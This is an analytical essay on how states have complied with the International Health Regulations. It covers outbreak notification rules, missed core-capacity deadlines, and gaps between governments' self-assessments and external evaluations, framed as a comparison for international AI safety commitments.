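# What compliance with the International Health Regulations suggests about international AI safety commitments

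## What the International Health Regulations require and how compliance is checked

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding international rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health risks that can cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, administers them. Each government must build a working disease surveillance system, tell WHO quickly about outbreaks that may endanger other countries, and answer when WHO asks about an outbreak it has learned of from another source. These duties apply to 196 countries, including all 194 WHO members, according to WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*.

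People who want international rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hope to get from governments and companies much the same things that the International Health Regulations (IHR) require of states, above all early warning of dangerous events and honest reports of how prepared they are. Such AI rules are too new to have much of a record. The IHR took effect in their present form in June 2007, so states have had almost two decades to keep or break them.

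The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind nearly every country partly because of their unusual legal form. Most treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them. WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of its member states, adopt health regulations that automatically bind every member unless it rejects them or files a reservation before a deadline. A state bound by the IHR is called a "State Party".

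### From a short list of diseases to any dangerous event

The Assembly adopted the first version in 1951 as the International Sanitary Regulations. They applied to six diseases, which *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* lists as cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus. The name changed to International Health Regulations in 1969, and by 1981, with smallpox eradicated, only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list. The rules did not require governments to notify WHO of outbreaks of any other disease.

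Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, judge that the old rules had lost their effectiveness and relevance by the mid-1990s, if not earlier. Besides the short list, they point to a second defect, which was that surveillance could draw only on information that governments supplied. Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, recounts that the Assembly called for a revision in 1995, seven years before the outbreak usually credited with prompting it.

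That outbreak was severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which emerged in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. *SARS, Governance and the Globalization of Disease* describes how the Chinese government first tried to suppress news of a mysterious respiratory disease but failed because word got out through e-mail, text messages and the local press. On 11 February 2003, about three months after the first cases, WHO received the first official report, which listed 305 people affected and five dead. From then until 17 April, the government admitted to an outbreak but hid its extent. SARS infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349 of them, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), and it spread well beyond China.

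SARS is an awkward case for a study of compliance. China's government concealed a dangerous epidemic but did not breach the notification duty then in force, because that duty covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

The Assembly adopted the revised IHR on 23 May 2005. They rest on the idea, explained in *Global Public Health Security*, that the best way to stop a disease from spreading worldwide is to find and contain it while it is still local. The revision therefore dropped the closed list, let WHO use information from sources other than governments, and required governments to be able to detect outbreaks. The Assembly amended the text again in 2024, and the amended version has applied to 182 of the 196 states since September 2025, but the main reporting duties and their article numbers did not change.

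### Building the system: Articles 5 and 13

Articles 5 and 13 require every State Party to develop and maintain "core capacities", which are the surveillance, laboratory, response and border functions listed in Annex 1. Article 5 covers detecting, assessing and reporting events, and Article 13 covers responding to them.

Annex 1 sets requirements for each level of a country's health system, starting with the village. Local health workers must be able to detect more illness or death than is normal for the place and season, and to report the essential facts upward immediately. An intermediate level, such as a province, confirms these reports and forwards anything urgent to the national government. The national government must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours, at any hour, and to have samples analysed at home or in a partner laboratory abroad. A separate part of the annex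 covers airports, ports and land crossings.

Sanitary conventions had long set standards for ports. Patel and George write in *Updating the International Health Regulations* that the 2005 version was new in setting minimum standards for a country's domestic health system. Those standards are far more expensive to meet. Each state had five years to meet them, starting when the IHR took effect for that state. It could get two more years by showing a justified need and a plan, and WHO's Director-General could grant up to another two in exceptional circumstances. In Article 44, richer states agreed to help the others "to the extent possible", without committing to a specific amount of money.

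### Reporting an event: Article 6 and the decision instrument

Article 6 requires a government to assess events on its territory using the decision instrument in Annex 2. If an event qualifies, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that must be reachable at all times. It must then keep sending timely and accurate details, including laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths. The duty extends beyond infectious disease. The Pan American Health Organization, which serves as WHO's office for the Americas, lists chemical, radiological and nuclear events alongside biological ones, as well as events of unknown cause (PAHO, 2023).

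A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent report once it reaches the national level, then 24 hours from the end of the assessment to notify WHO. Neither limit starts when the first patient falls ill, so a country whose clinics miss an outbreak for a month can still notify on time under Article 6, though it has then failed under Article 5. Outsiders also rarely know on which day officials finished an assessment, so they can seldom prove from the date of a notification alone that it was late.

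The decision instrument has three ways in. For four diseases a single case is enough and the government has nothing to weigh: smallpox, poliomyelitis caused by wild-type poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. A second group always goes through the instrument's questions because of its history of rapid international spread. In WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* that group consists of cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, along with diseases of special national or regional concern, dengue for example. Everything else of potential international concern goes through the same questions, including events of unknown cause; the 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease whose cause is unknown or new. In substance, the questions are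 these:

- Has the event done serious harm to public health, or could it?
- Is it unusual, or something that health officials had no reason to expect?
- Does it carry a significant risk of spreading to other countries?
- Is there a significant danger that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A state must notify if it answers "yes" to any two questions. If it answers "yes" to fewer, it may wait but must reassess as more information comes in.

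The examples that WHO prints with the questions are not binding, but they show that the threshold for reporting is meant to be low. Infections among health staff count towards a serious impact, as does a need for outside help, so a weak laboratory is itself a reason to report. An unknown agent makes an event unusual. If the instrument had existed in early 2003, the Guangdong outbreak would easily have met the threshold, because hundreds of people were ill and no one knew the cause. Those facts would have given two "yes" answers, whether or not the disease had left the province.

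Under the fourth question, a government must treat the risk that others will close their borders as a reason to notify, although the same risk is its best reason for keeping quiet. Researchers at the universities of Ottawa and Geneva studied the instrument in its early years. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* summarises their conclusion that when states fail to notify, the likely causes are poor surveillance, poor flow of information inside the country, or fear of travel and trade restrictions, and probably not a fault in the instrument. But Patel and George list the instrument's lack of clarity among the weaknesses that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed. The early studies came before most of the hard cases, so they cannot settle whether the instrument is at fault. Words like "serious" and "significant" leave room for judgement by the government that has the most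 to lose from notifying.

### Asking a silent state: Articles 9 and 10

Under Article 9 of the 2005 revision, WHO may take account of reports from other sources, such as a newspaper, a doctor or a neighbouring state, without waiting for the government concerned to report. Other states must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller. WHO may keep a source confidential only where it can justify doing so, which gives little protection to a doctor who bypasses a ministry to report.

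Before acting on an unofficial report, WHO must ask the state concerned to verify it under Article 10. Within 24 hours, the state must send a first reply or an acknowledgement, along with whatever public health information it has available on the event. An acknowledgement alone therefore meets only half of the duty. WHO usually does not know how much information the state had at the time.

WHO must also offer to collaborate, which can include helping with an on-site assessment. The state may decline, and Article 10 gives WHO no right to send people in. WHO's main recourse is to share what it knows with other states, which it should do if the risk is grave enough. Otherwise, Article 11 requires WHO to keep what a state has notified in confidence from other states until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread or the declaration of an emergency. The confidentiality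 matters because a state will send fewer reports if it expects every early and uncertain one to reach its trading partners.

### Raising the alarm and restraining the reaction: Articles 12 and 43

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is the formal alert under the IHR. Article 1 defines it as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether an event qualifies after consulting the affected state and a committee of outside experts. The state can object but cannot veto the decision. *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Welsh, 2022) observes that this power depends in practice on the person who holds the office.

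A state must notify the WHO of an event that meets two of the four criteria, but meeting them does not make the event a PHEIC. The United States' Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confuses the two in its guide to the IHR, which says that such an event becomes a PHEIC. Most events that states must notify fall far short of a global emergency. Only a few emergencies have been declared, beginning with H1N1 influenza in 2009 and including polio, Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox.

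After a declaration, WHO issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers, which the IHR define as non-binding. Article 43 allows states to go further than WHO recommends, for instance by banning travel, if these "additional health measures" rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and if no reasonably available alternative would give the same protection with less disruption. A state that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons, unless a WHO recommendation already covers the measure. It must also review the measure within three months. WHO may ask the state to reconsider but cannot compel it to do so.

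Article 43 matters as much for reporting as for travel. A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourism, and the main assurance it gets in return is that other governments will keep their reactions in proportion. If they overreact, the next government with an outbreak has a reason not to report it.

### Who checks

Article 54 requires states to report to the Health Assembly on how they are implementing the IHR, in the manner the Assembly decides. In practice they report every year.

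Every year, each state must submit a State Party Self-Assessment Annual Report (SPAR), in which it scores its own core capacities.

In the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary review in use since 2016, outside experts and host-country officials jointly score the country's capacities in 19 technical areas. The results appear online.

Both tools measure whether a state could detect and report an outbreak, but not whether it did report one on time and in full. The only way to check that is through Articles 9 and 10, which work when someone outside the government notices an outbreak and speaks up. The 2005 text has no compliance body and sets no penalty for a breach.

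### Why states fall short

Scholars of international law have two standard explanations for why states break commitments, and they lead to different remedies. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes one of them, now known as the managerial view. It assumes that states generally tend to keep their agreements, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, bureaucracies follow rules by habit, and recalculating the costs and benefits of every promise would take more effort than it is worth. The paper acknowledges that counting cases can't prove this assumption or its opposite. It argues that states rarely violate treaties wilfully. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or the promised change takes longer than the treaty allowed. On this view, the remedies are clearer rules, money and technical help, and enough openness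 for problems to come to light.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but argue that this proves little. They give the example of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them after rehearsals are cut, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they mostly choose ones that require little. On this view, a treaty's depth matters more than its compliance rate, where depth means how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

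They illustrate the point with a model of two states that each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to lower it. Each would gain temporarily by cheating while the other complies, so each deters the other by threatening to return to high tariffs for some number of periods. For a 5 percent cut, a threat of two periods is enough. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, and beyond a cut of about 37 percent even permanent retaliation is not enough. The figures apply only to this example, but the relationship holds more generally. Deeper commitments need stronger enforcement, and good compliance with shallow commitments is not evidence that deeper ones can do without it.

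The IHR contain both shallow and deep obligations. Acknowledging an e-mail from WHO is shallow, while announcing an outbreak in the middle of a tourist season is deep because many governments would not do it unprompted. Core capacities are harder to classify because a country wants working laboratories for its own sake but may not be able to pay for them. Patel and George attribute shortfalls in core capacities mainly to a lack of funds in low-income countries and reject the idea of widespread indifference.

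The two explanations predict different patterns of failure. If the managerial view is right, failures should be concentrated in poor states and decline as those states receive help. If the enforcement view is right, capable states should fail too, most often when disclosure would hurt them most. A single case seldom shows which explanation applies, because a ministry that has no test results and one that is withholding them can send WHO the same uninformative reply. Welsh describes a difference in priorities that fits neither explanation neatly. Rich countries mostly want fast information about outbreaks elsewhere, while poor ones want resources for their own health services, and a warning is of little use to a country that cannot act on it. She doubts that harsher penalties are the answer, and notes that only a small minority of international agreements include punishment clauses.

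A rule may also fail to cover the event, as happened with SARS. Chayes and Chayes come close to this point when they discuss ambiguity. They note that broad language leaves room for rival readings, whereas precise language creates loopholes, because whatever a list omits appears to be allowed. But when a rule is ambiguous, the parties can argue in good faith over whether a duty applies. In 2002 the duty plainly did not apply, because the rule covered only three diseases. Neither aid nor penalties could have changed that. The rule had to be redrafted, and the decision instrument is the result. It keeps a short list where certainty matters most and relies on general questions for the rest, but it leaves the answers to the state concerned.

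### International AI safety commitments

"International AI safety commitments" is a loose term for four different kinds of arrangement. The first is public pledges about testing and safeguards by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The second is reporting laws. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". These laws are domestic, but the companies they cover operate across borders, and the duty to report a dangerous event promptly is the closest equivalent in AI to Article 6. The third is joint declarations by governments, which state intentions but create no legal duty. The fourth is proposed treaties, some of which include a verification regime, meaning arrangements that let one party check that another is keeping the agreement without relying on its word. Of the four, only a treaty would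 bind states to one another as the IHR do. Under company pledges and reporting laws, the party that has to disclose is a private firm, which has to consider the reactions of competitors and shareholders rather than those of trading partners, as a State Party does.

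## The missed deadlines for core capacities

Nearly all states had five years, until June 2012, to build their core capacities. By then 42 of 193 states had declared that they met the standard. Another 118 asked for and received a two-year extension, and the remaining 33 did neither. The total excludes three states that joined the IHR after June 2007 and had later deadlines. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) gives these counts and contains the report of a committee of 13 experts who met in November 2014 to advise on a second round of extensions.

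The committee met five months after the first extension ended. By then, the number of states declaring that they had the core capacities had risen by 22, but the number that neither declared this nor asked for more time had also risen.

| | Declared the standard met | Asked for more time | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 42 | 118 | 33 |
| November 2014 | 64 | 81 | 48 |

The figure of 64 is probably too high. *Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori et al., 2016) points out that it rests on self-assessments, which are unreliable when no one outside the government validates them.

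Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, write that only 60 countries reported in 2014. This lower figure counts states that sent WHO a self-assessment, whatever it contained, while the 64 counts states that said they had met the standard. However, Tsai and Turbat cite no source for the 60, and it may be an imprecise version of the 64. The 64 is safer to use because it comes from WHO's own committee, and Tappero, Cassell and colleagues (2017), in *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions*, give the matching share, 33 percent.

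Second extensions were meant for exceptional circumstances, but the committee advised the Director-General to grant one to every state that had asked and to any that asked later. She was to note whether each request included the required new plan and whether the plan was adequate, but a missing or inadequate plan was not grounds for refusal. Gostin and colleagues report that all 81 states got their extension to 2016.

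The committee proposed giving the 48 silent states a reminder about transparency, an offer of help and another chance to request an extension. It guessed that some had met the standard without saying so and others had not met it. Any that had not were by then in breach of a binding duty.

The IHR provide for no third extension. Around the end of 2015, months before the final deadline, WHO told its Executive Board that not many countries had fully built the capacities. Two of the four international commissions that reviewed the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 proposed a new target date of 2020. The Health Assembly opted for a five-year strategic plan on preparedness, which it welcomed in 2018, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the Ebola Outbreak and Response*. After that, reporting no longer showed which states had met the standard. WHO's report on 2023, for example, gives how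 many states filed a self-assessment but not how many have the capacities the IHR require.

### Why states missed the date

Lack of money is the best-supported explanation for the missed deadlines. The IHR required states to build core capacities but provided no fund for this, only a loose promise of help in Article 44. States asking for a second extension cited financial trouble and a shortage of staff. The WHO committee listed low domestic investment, high staff turnover and limited international solidarity with the weakest countries among the main obstacles. Gostin and colleagues put the funding shortfall for core capacities at $3.4 billion a year, while one of the Ebola commissions estimated the expected losses from pandemics at $60 billion a year.

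Large sums eventually arrived in response to an epidemic, more than two years after the deadline. In December 2014 the United States Congress gave the CDC $1.2 billion in emergency money. Part of it was for ending the Ebola epidemic and part was for the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership that 29 countries and several international bodies had launched that February to help countries detect and contain outbreaks. The United States later committed more than $1 billion to this work in 31 countries and the Caribbean Community. Tappero and colleagues report that all of the first 17 countries started or expanded training for field epidemiologists, and 16 set up or strengthened a national emergency operations centre. They work for the CDC, whose programme they are describing, and they do not say how many of the 17 went on to meet the IHR standard. Still, poor states did build capacity once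 someone paid for it, as the managerial view of compliance predicts.

A lack of money only partly explains the missed deadlines. The 2014 committee found significant difficulties in every region, including rich ones. Countries' self-reported scores for 2024 are also only loosely related to wealth. Thailand gave itself 89 percent overall, close to Sweden's 90, while Brunei, which is much richer than Thailand, gave itself 71. These comparisons are weak evidence because governments grade themselves, but they suggest that political priority matters too.

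Competing needs show up most clearly in the extension requests. One state cited "mass vaccination campaigns competing for resources" and several outbreaks it was already fighting. Others described three decades of conflict, or a military and political crisis that had disorganised the health system at every level. Requests also cited natural disasters, and some small states said their size was the problem. Governments had to show exceptional circumstances to get an extension, so they had good reason to stress their troubles. Some of the troubles were plainly real, but the reasons given also included "the need for more time", which is not exceptional for a state that has missed a deadline.

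It is harder to show that states fell short because missing the deadline carried no penalty, since no one can observe what they would have done if threatened with one. The committee does offer one piece of direct evidence. It lists some governments' focus on extending the deadlines "rather than on an expansion of capacities" as an obstacle. The growing number of states that did not respond to WHO also supports this explanation, because a state that ignored WHO got a reminder, while one that asked for more time was supposed to write a plan and admit that it was behind.

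Proposals to give states a stronger reason to act came only after Ebola. One of four commissions, convened by the US National Academy of Medicine, wanted donors to fund health systems only in countries that accepted outside assessment. It also wanted the International Monetary Fund to include pandemic preparedness in its reviews of national economies, which affect a country's access to capital. The other three recommended nothing similar. Penalties would have done little for a country at war, and cutting aid to a state because it lacks laboratories could leave it with even fewer.

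The standards were also vague. Annex 1 lists what a health system must be able to do but mostly doesn't specify how well or how often. In 2014, two years after the first deadline, the committee was still recommending that WHO consider defining the basic capacities every country should have. The National Academy's commission likewise called for "precise benchmarks" that went beyond checklists. WHO's questionnaire at the time had 256 items by Tsai and Turbat's count, but ticking them off does not show that a system works in an outbreak.

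However, vagueness probably explains few of the failures. None of the obstacles that the committee quotes from the extension requests is a complaint that the standard was unclear. Vagueness did make the count of failures less reliable, because without an agreed threshold, two governments with the same laboratories could honestly give different answers, and WHO had no firm basis for correcting either.

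### Filing rates and scores since 2016

States have improved most at filing the yearly self-assessment, the SPAR. In 2018, Tsai and Turbat found published scores from 127 states for 2016 and 163 for 2017. Coverage was still incomplete during the COVID-19 pandemic, when PAHO (2021) counted reports from 29 of the 35 states in the Americas. For 2023, 194 of 196 states filed, or 99 percent, the highest rate since 2010, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Every country in WHO's African region filed for the seventh year running, so the poorest region has one of the best records on this duty. For 2025, 191 of 197 states filed, or 97 percent, according to WHO's latest report, as quoted in Ramakrishnan's *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (2026).

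This is a real gain, since a decade earlier a quarter of states had not told WHO whether they had met the deadline. It is also what Downs and his colleagues would expect, because filing a form is a shallow commitment. It takes a few weeks of officials' time, and WHO provides an electronic form and help from its regional offices. It is also easy to check, because the public web page for WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool (SPAR)* shows whether each state has submitted its report.

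The scores in the reports are much less impressive, with a global average of 64 percent for 2024 on WHO's *SPAR* portal. Europe averaged 74 percent, the Americas 64 and Africa 50, while the Western Pacific, South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean each averaged 66. States place themselves on one of five levels for each indicator, worth from 20 to 100 percent, so an average of 64 means that the typical answer is a little above the middle level, not that 64 percent of states comply. Scores also vary widely within regions. In the Americas, Canada reported 96 percent and Suriname 40.

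It is difficult to say whether capacities have grown since the deadlines. WHO widened the form in 2021 to 15 capacities and 35 indicators, as WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* explains, so earlier averages are not directly comparable with later ones. Scores on the new form have not risen steadily in the Western Pacific. The average there went from 68 percent in 2021 to 72 in 2022 and down to 66 in 2023, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations core capacities in the Western Pacific Region*, and it was still 66 in 2024. Ramakrishnan, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, complains that WHO's report on 2025 gives the filing rate without showing which capacities have improved.

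The most detailed breakdown by capacity is from 2017. In the scores that Tsai and Turbat tabulate for that year, the weakest area was chemical events, at 55 percent, followed by border posts, radiation emergencies and human resources, each at 59 or 60. Diseases that pass from animals to people scored 85, surveillance 83 and laboratories 81. Chemical and radiation emergencies depend heavily on agencies outside the health ministry, and the 2014 committee had already identified one obstacle as the mistaken belief that the IHR are the health ministry's responsibility alone. Other sectors have since become more involved, and their participation in the yearly report rose by six percentage points in 2023, to 76 percent.

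The high score for surveillance calls for more caution. In April 2026 WHO listed disease detection and emergency response among the areas where progress remained harder, and attributed this to limits in countries' capacity, financing and operations. Both can be true, because governments graded themselves in 2017 and WHO was assessing its own results nine years later. But anyone relying only on the self-scores would have expected the problems to be in other areas.

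Funding is still the main complaint. At the Health Assembly in May 2026, India pointed to persistent gaps in sustainable financing and in countries' ability to meet the core capacity requirements. Ecuador asked for lasting resources for surveillance and response, and Uganda, then handling Ebola cases, asked for predictable financing. These statements come from AI-assisted meeting notes by the People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners (PHM, 2026), so the wording may not be exact. CIDRAP's *Fragile progress on global public health under threat* reports that aid cuts by the United States and other wealthy countries have weakened disease surveillance. The use of aid is also disputed. Ramakrishnan notes that international help tends to go to surveillance, which donors usually favour, at the expense of the capacity to respond.

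The deadline gave WHO an occasion to ask every government about its progress, and by November 2014 three-quarters had answered. The committee also credited states with progress since 2007, including working focal points, wider use of early warning systems and closer contact between human and animal health services, though nothing shows how much of this the deadline caused. But the deadline came with no money, so a ministry that could not afford a laboratory in 2012 might still be unable to afford one in 2014. There was also no outside check, so WHO could not tell how many of the 64 governments that said they had the core capacities actually had them.

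## Self-assessment compared with joint external evaluation

In March 2015, WHO was able to compare what some governments had reported with what they actually had. Ebola was spreading in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and WHO's regional offices sent teams to see whether other countries could cope with an imported case. Of the countries assessed in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 84 percent had stated in their yearly self-assessments that they had emergency plans for their airports, ports and land crossings, but the teams found such plans in only 30 percent. All of them had reported a committee to coordinate IHR work across ministries, but the teams found one in only 25 percent.

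Bell, Tappero and colleagues (2017), in *Joint External Evaluation*, give these figures and suggest that self-reports might not reflect some countries' real capacities. The teams worked from an Ebola checklist, which served a different purpose from the yearly form, so a border plan that never mentioned Ebola may have satisfied the form but failed the checklist. This difference explains the figures for committees less well, because a country needs the same committee whatever the disease, and perhaps many of the committees existed only on paper.

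The extension committee had recommended that WHO stop relying on self-assessment alone. In February 2016 WHO approved the joint external evaluation (JEE), which was based partly on a tool that six countries had tried out for the Global Health Security Agenda. The yearly self-assessment stayed in place, so a state that volunteers for a JEE gets two scores for much the same things.

### How each score comes about

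The SPAR is the simpler of the two. WHO prompts governments to begin around the middle of each year, and each one gathers information from the ministries and agencies that share the work. For each of its 35 indicators, the form lists the attributes a country must have to claim each of five levels, which are spaced 20 points apart. The government picks a level without needing any outsider's agreement, and WHO publishes the result.

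This form dates from 2018, when it had 24 indicators. Before that, governments answered the 256-item questionnaire, which produced a percentage for each capacity.

A government starts a JEE by sending WHO a written request. It first grades itself on the JEE's form, which is more detailed than the SPAR and has 56 indicators in its third edition, according to *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*. WHO then assembles a team of about eight to twelve experts from a roster that held some 400 names in 2017, drawn from government agencies, international bodies and universities. The experts read the self-assessment before they travel. For about a week they discuss the 19 technical areas with their hosts and visit a few sites. The experts and their hosts then agree on a score for each indicator and on three to five priority actions for each area.

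The external experts and the host country agree on the scores in a joint external evaluation (JEE). In Vanuatu in June 2025, for example, 11 experts from nine countries reached consensus with their hosts, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* of that country. A JEE score is therefore partly the host's own opinion, but the host has had to defend it.

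*Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity* (Guyo, Berta and colleagues, 2022) describes South Sudan's evaluation of October 2017. Nine outside experts and 25 national ones reviewed the government's self-assessment, inspected Juba's airport and the Nimule border crossing, and agreed on 48 scores. Level 1 means no capacity and level 2 means limited capacity. At level 3, the capacity is in place but has no secure funding or is not in the national health plan. Level 4 requires the capacity to be sustainable for a few more years, and at level 5 the country also helps others to build it.

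South Sudan scored 1 on 30 indicators, 2 on 12 and higher on only six. The mean was 1.5, or 30 percent on the SPAR's scale, where a country with no capacity still gets 20 percent. The four surveillance indicators scored between 2 and 4 and the four laboratory indicators 1 or 2, so the country was better at noticing an outbreak than at identifying its cause. Guyo and colleagues attribute the low scores to years of civil conflict and the better surveillance to long investment in a disease reporting system.

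If the government had rated itself one level higher on every indicator, about the gap that early comparisons of the two methods found elsewhere, its score would have been 50 percent. A government can reach such a figure without lying, because an official may consider a capacity present once there is a written emergency plan, while an external evaluator also asks who pays for the plan and whether anyone has ever used it.

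WHO only encourages countries to publish JEE findings, although Bell and colleagues call the evaluation "wholly transparent". South Sudan's health ministry gave permission before anyone shared the report with other organisations. Publication can also be slow. Experts visited Solomon Islands in September 2024, and WHO published the report in December 2025.

### The size of the gap

Tsai and Katz (2018), in *Measuring Global Health Security*, compared the first published joint external evaluations with self-assessments from the same year. In the 32 countries that had both, the external scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on the five-point scale, or 20 to 30 percentage points. If a country rated its own capacity "demonstrated", external evaluators would typically have rated it "developed" or lower.

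Tsai and Turbat extended the comparison to 74 countries with published JEEs. The table shows some of their averages, with the JEE scores converted to percentages.

| Capacity | Self-assessment for 2017 | JEE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 79 | 50 | 29 |
| Preparedness | 70 | 44 | 26 |
| Laboratories | 81 | 56 | 25 |
| Surveillance | 83 | 66 | 17 |
| Chemical events | 55 | 45 | 11 |
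| Human resources | 60 | 58 | 2 |

The two columns cover different groups of countries, since 163 had self-scores and only 74 had a JEE, so the gaps between them are approximate. The conversion also understates the difference, because the lowest JEE score becomes 20 percent, while a country could score zero on the old questionnaire.

Tsai and Turbat examined whether governments were inflating their scores on purpose. They reasoned that this should be harder in freer countries, where journalists and citizens can expose a false claim, so those countries should have smaller gaps between their self-assessed and external scores. In a simple comparison using Freedom House's civil liberties ratings, freer countries had larger gaps. Civil liberties made no statistically significant difference once the analysis included the United Nations' index of human development, which combines health, education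 and income. More developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.9).

Tsai and Turbat conclude that the main cause was that highly developed countries interpreted the standards differently. That may be right, but their test could easily have missed deliberate inflation. Civil liberties are a crude measure of a health ministry's honesty. All 74 countries had also agreed to external evaluation, so the sample excluded any government that avoided it because it had something to hide.

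The link with development has not held up well either. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) matched 108 JEEs from 93 states with self-assessments from the same year. Self-scores exceeded JEE scores by an average of 11 points in high-income countries, 12 in low-income countries, and 15 to 17 in middle-income countries. Most of the high-income pairs came from 2016 and 2017, when the average gap worldwide was widest, so if anything the timing should have widened the gap for high-income countries. Inflated self-scores seem to be common at every income level, and no one has shown how much of the inflation is deliberate.

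### Why the scores moved closer together

The gap between countries' self-assessment scores and their external evaluation scores narrowed sharply between 2017 and 2018. *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour, 2019) reports an 18-point gap in 2017, when self-scores averaged 75 percent and external scores 56 percent. In 2018, with the new State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting (SPAR) form, the averages were 53.2 and 52.6 percent. The two scores also ranked countries more similarly, with the correlation rising from 0.59 to 0.87.

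Bishowkarma and colleagues found a smaller but still large improvement over a longer period:

| Period | JEEs compared | Average excess of self-score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 52 | 20 |
| 2018–2020 | 31 | 8 |
| July 2022–2023 | 22 | 6 |

Only three evaluations fell between January 2021 and June 2022, during the pandemic, too few to say anything.

Kandel and colleagues attribute much of the change to the new form. On the old questionnaire, a country could get a high percentage by adding up many small items, while on the new one it has to choose a single level with specific requirements. They also say that countries had learned from the external evaluations, which brought ministries together to agree on the answers.

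There is some evidence that the external evaluations affected self-scores independently of the change in the form. Tsai and Turbat found that self-scores fell significantly between 2016 and 2017, before the form changed. They suggest that governments were adopting the evaluators' standards, or perhaps correcting their claims before experts arrived to check them, but also mention lack of money as a possible reason. If either of the first two explanations is right, outside review improves self-assessment even though nobody is punished for a high score.

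Bishowkarma and colleagues used only pairs of scores from the same calendar year, so every self-score in their study came from a government that outside experts visited that year. A ministry that has just agreed to a score of 2 with those experts has little reason to send WHO a 4 a few months later. The convergence in the study therefore does not show how accurately a government grades itself when no visit is due, or when it has never allowed one.

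The two kinds of assessment also agree less than they appear to. In the latest period, their scores did not differ significantly in statistical terms on 25 of the 28 indicators, but with only 22 evaluations, a moderate difference can easily go undetected. One of the three indicators that still differed was the work of the National IHR Focal Point, the office that must notify WHO of an outbreak. Across all years, governments overrated their early warning surveillance by more than 20 points on average, one of the largest gaps for any indicator, though it narrowed later.

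The two methods disagreed most about countries scoring between 40 and 80 percent, a range that includes the 2024 global SPAR average of 64. They agreed much better for countries below 40 percent, which makes sense because a government that gives itself a low score can't be overstating its capacity by much. Donors can therefore trust a very low self-score more than a middling one.

Everyone who wrote this study works for WHO, which uses SPAR scores to track its own targets and so has an interest in finding them reliable. The study does report results that are unflattering to the SPAR, including the remaining gaps. An independent paper, *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR)*, found a similar pattern, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.79 on matched items and generally lower scores from the JEE. The two methods thus tend to rank countries in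 a similar order even where their scores differ.

Even if SPAR and JEE scores agreed, the two forms would not be interchangeable. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) compared the questions in the 2018 SPAR form with those in the second edition of the JEE, but did not compare scores. It found JEE counterparts for 23 of the SPAR's 24 indicators, but ten were only close matches, where the JEE tends to ask for more detail. For instance, a single SPAR indicator on communicating risks to the public corresponds to five in the JEE, including one on dealing with misinformation. The SPAR form also left out vaccination, most of the JEE's questions on drug-resistant microbes, and the quality of laboratories. A country could therefore answer every SPAR question accurately and still have serious weaknesses that only a JEE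 would pick up.

### Who volunteers

Countries took up the JEE quickly at first. By July 2017, less than a year and a half after WHO approved the tool, 52 countries had completed one. By October 2022, 115 had done so and 103 of those had published reports, according to *Key features of sustainable capacities for risk communication in health emergencies*. In July 2024, Bangladesh hosted the 157th mission and became one of 19 countries to have completed a second JEE, according to WHO's report on the visit. These figures imply that at most 138 states had taken part by then and at least 58 had not.

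Repeat visits are well behind schedule. WHO recommends a JEE every four to five years, so all 52 early volunteers were due for another by mid-2022. By mid-2024, only 19 countries had done one. The pandemic explains part of the delay. WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* page lists further missions to Ghana, Rwanda and Tajikistan in 2025.

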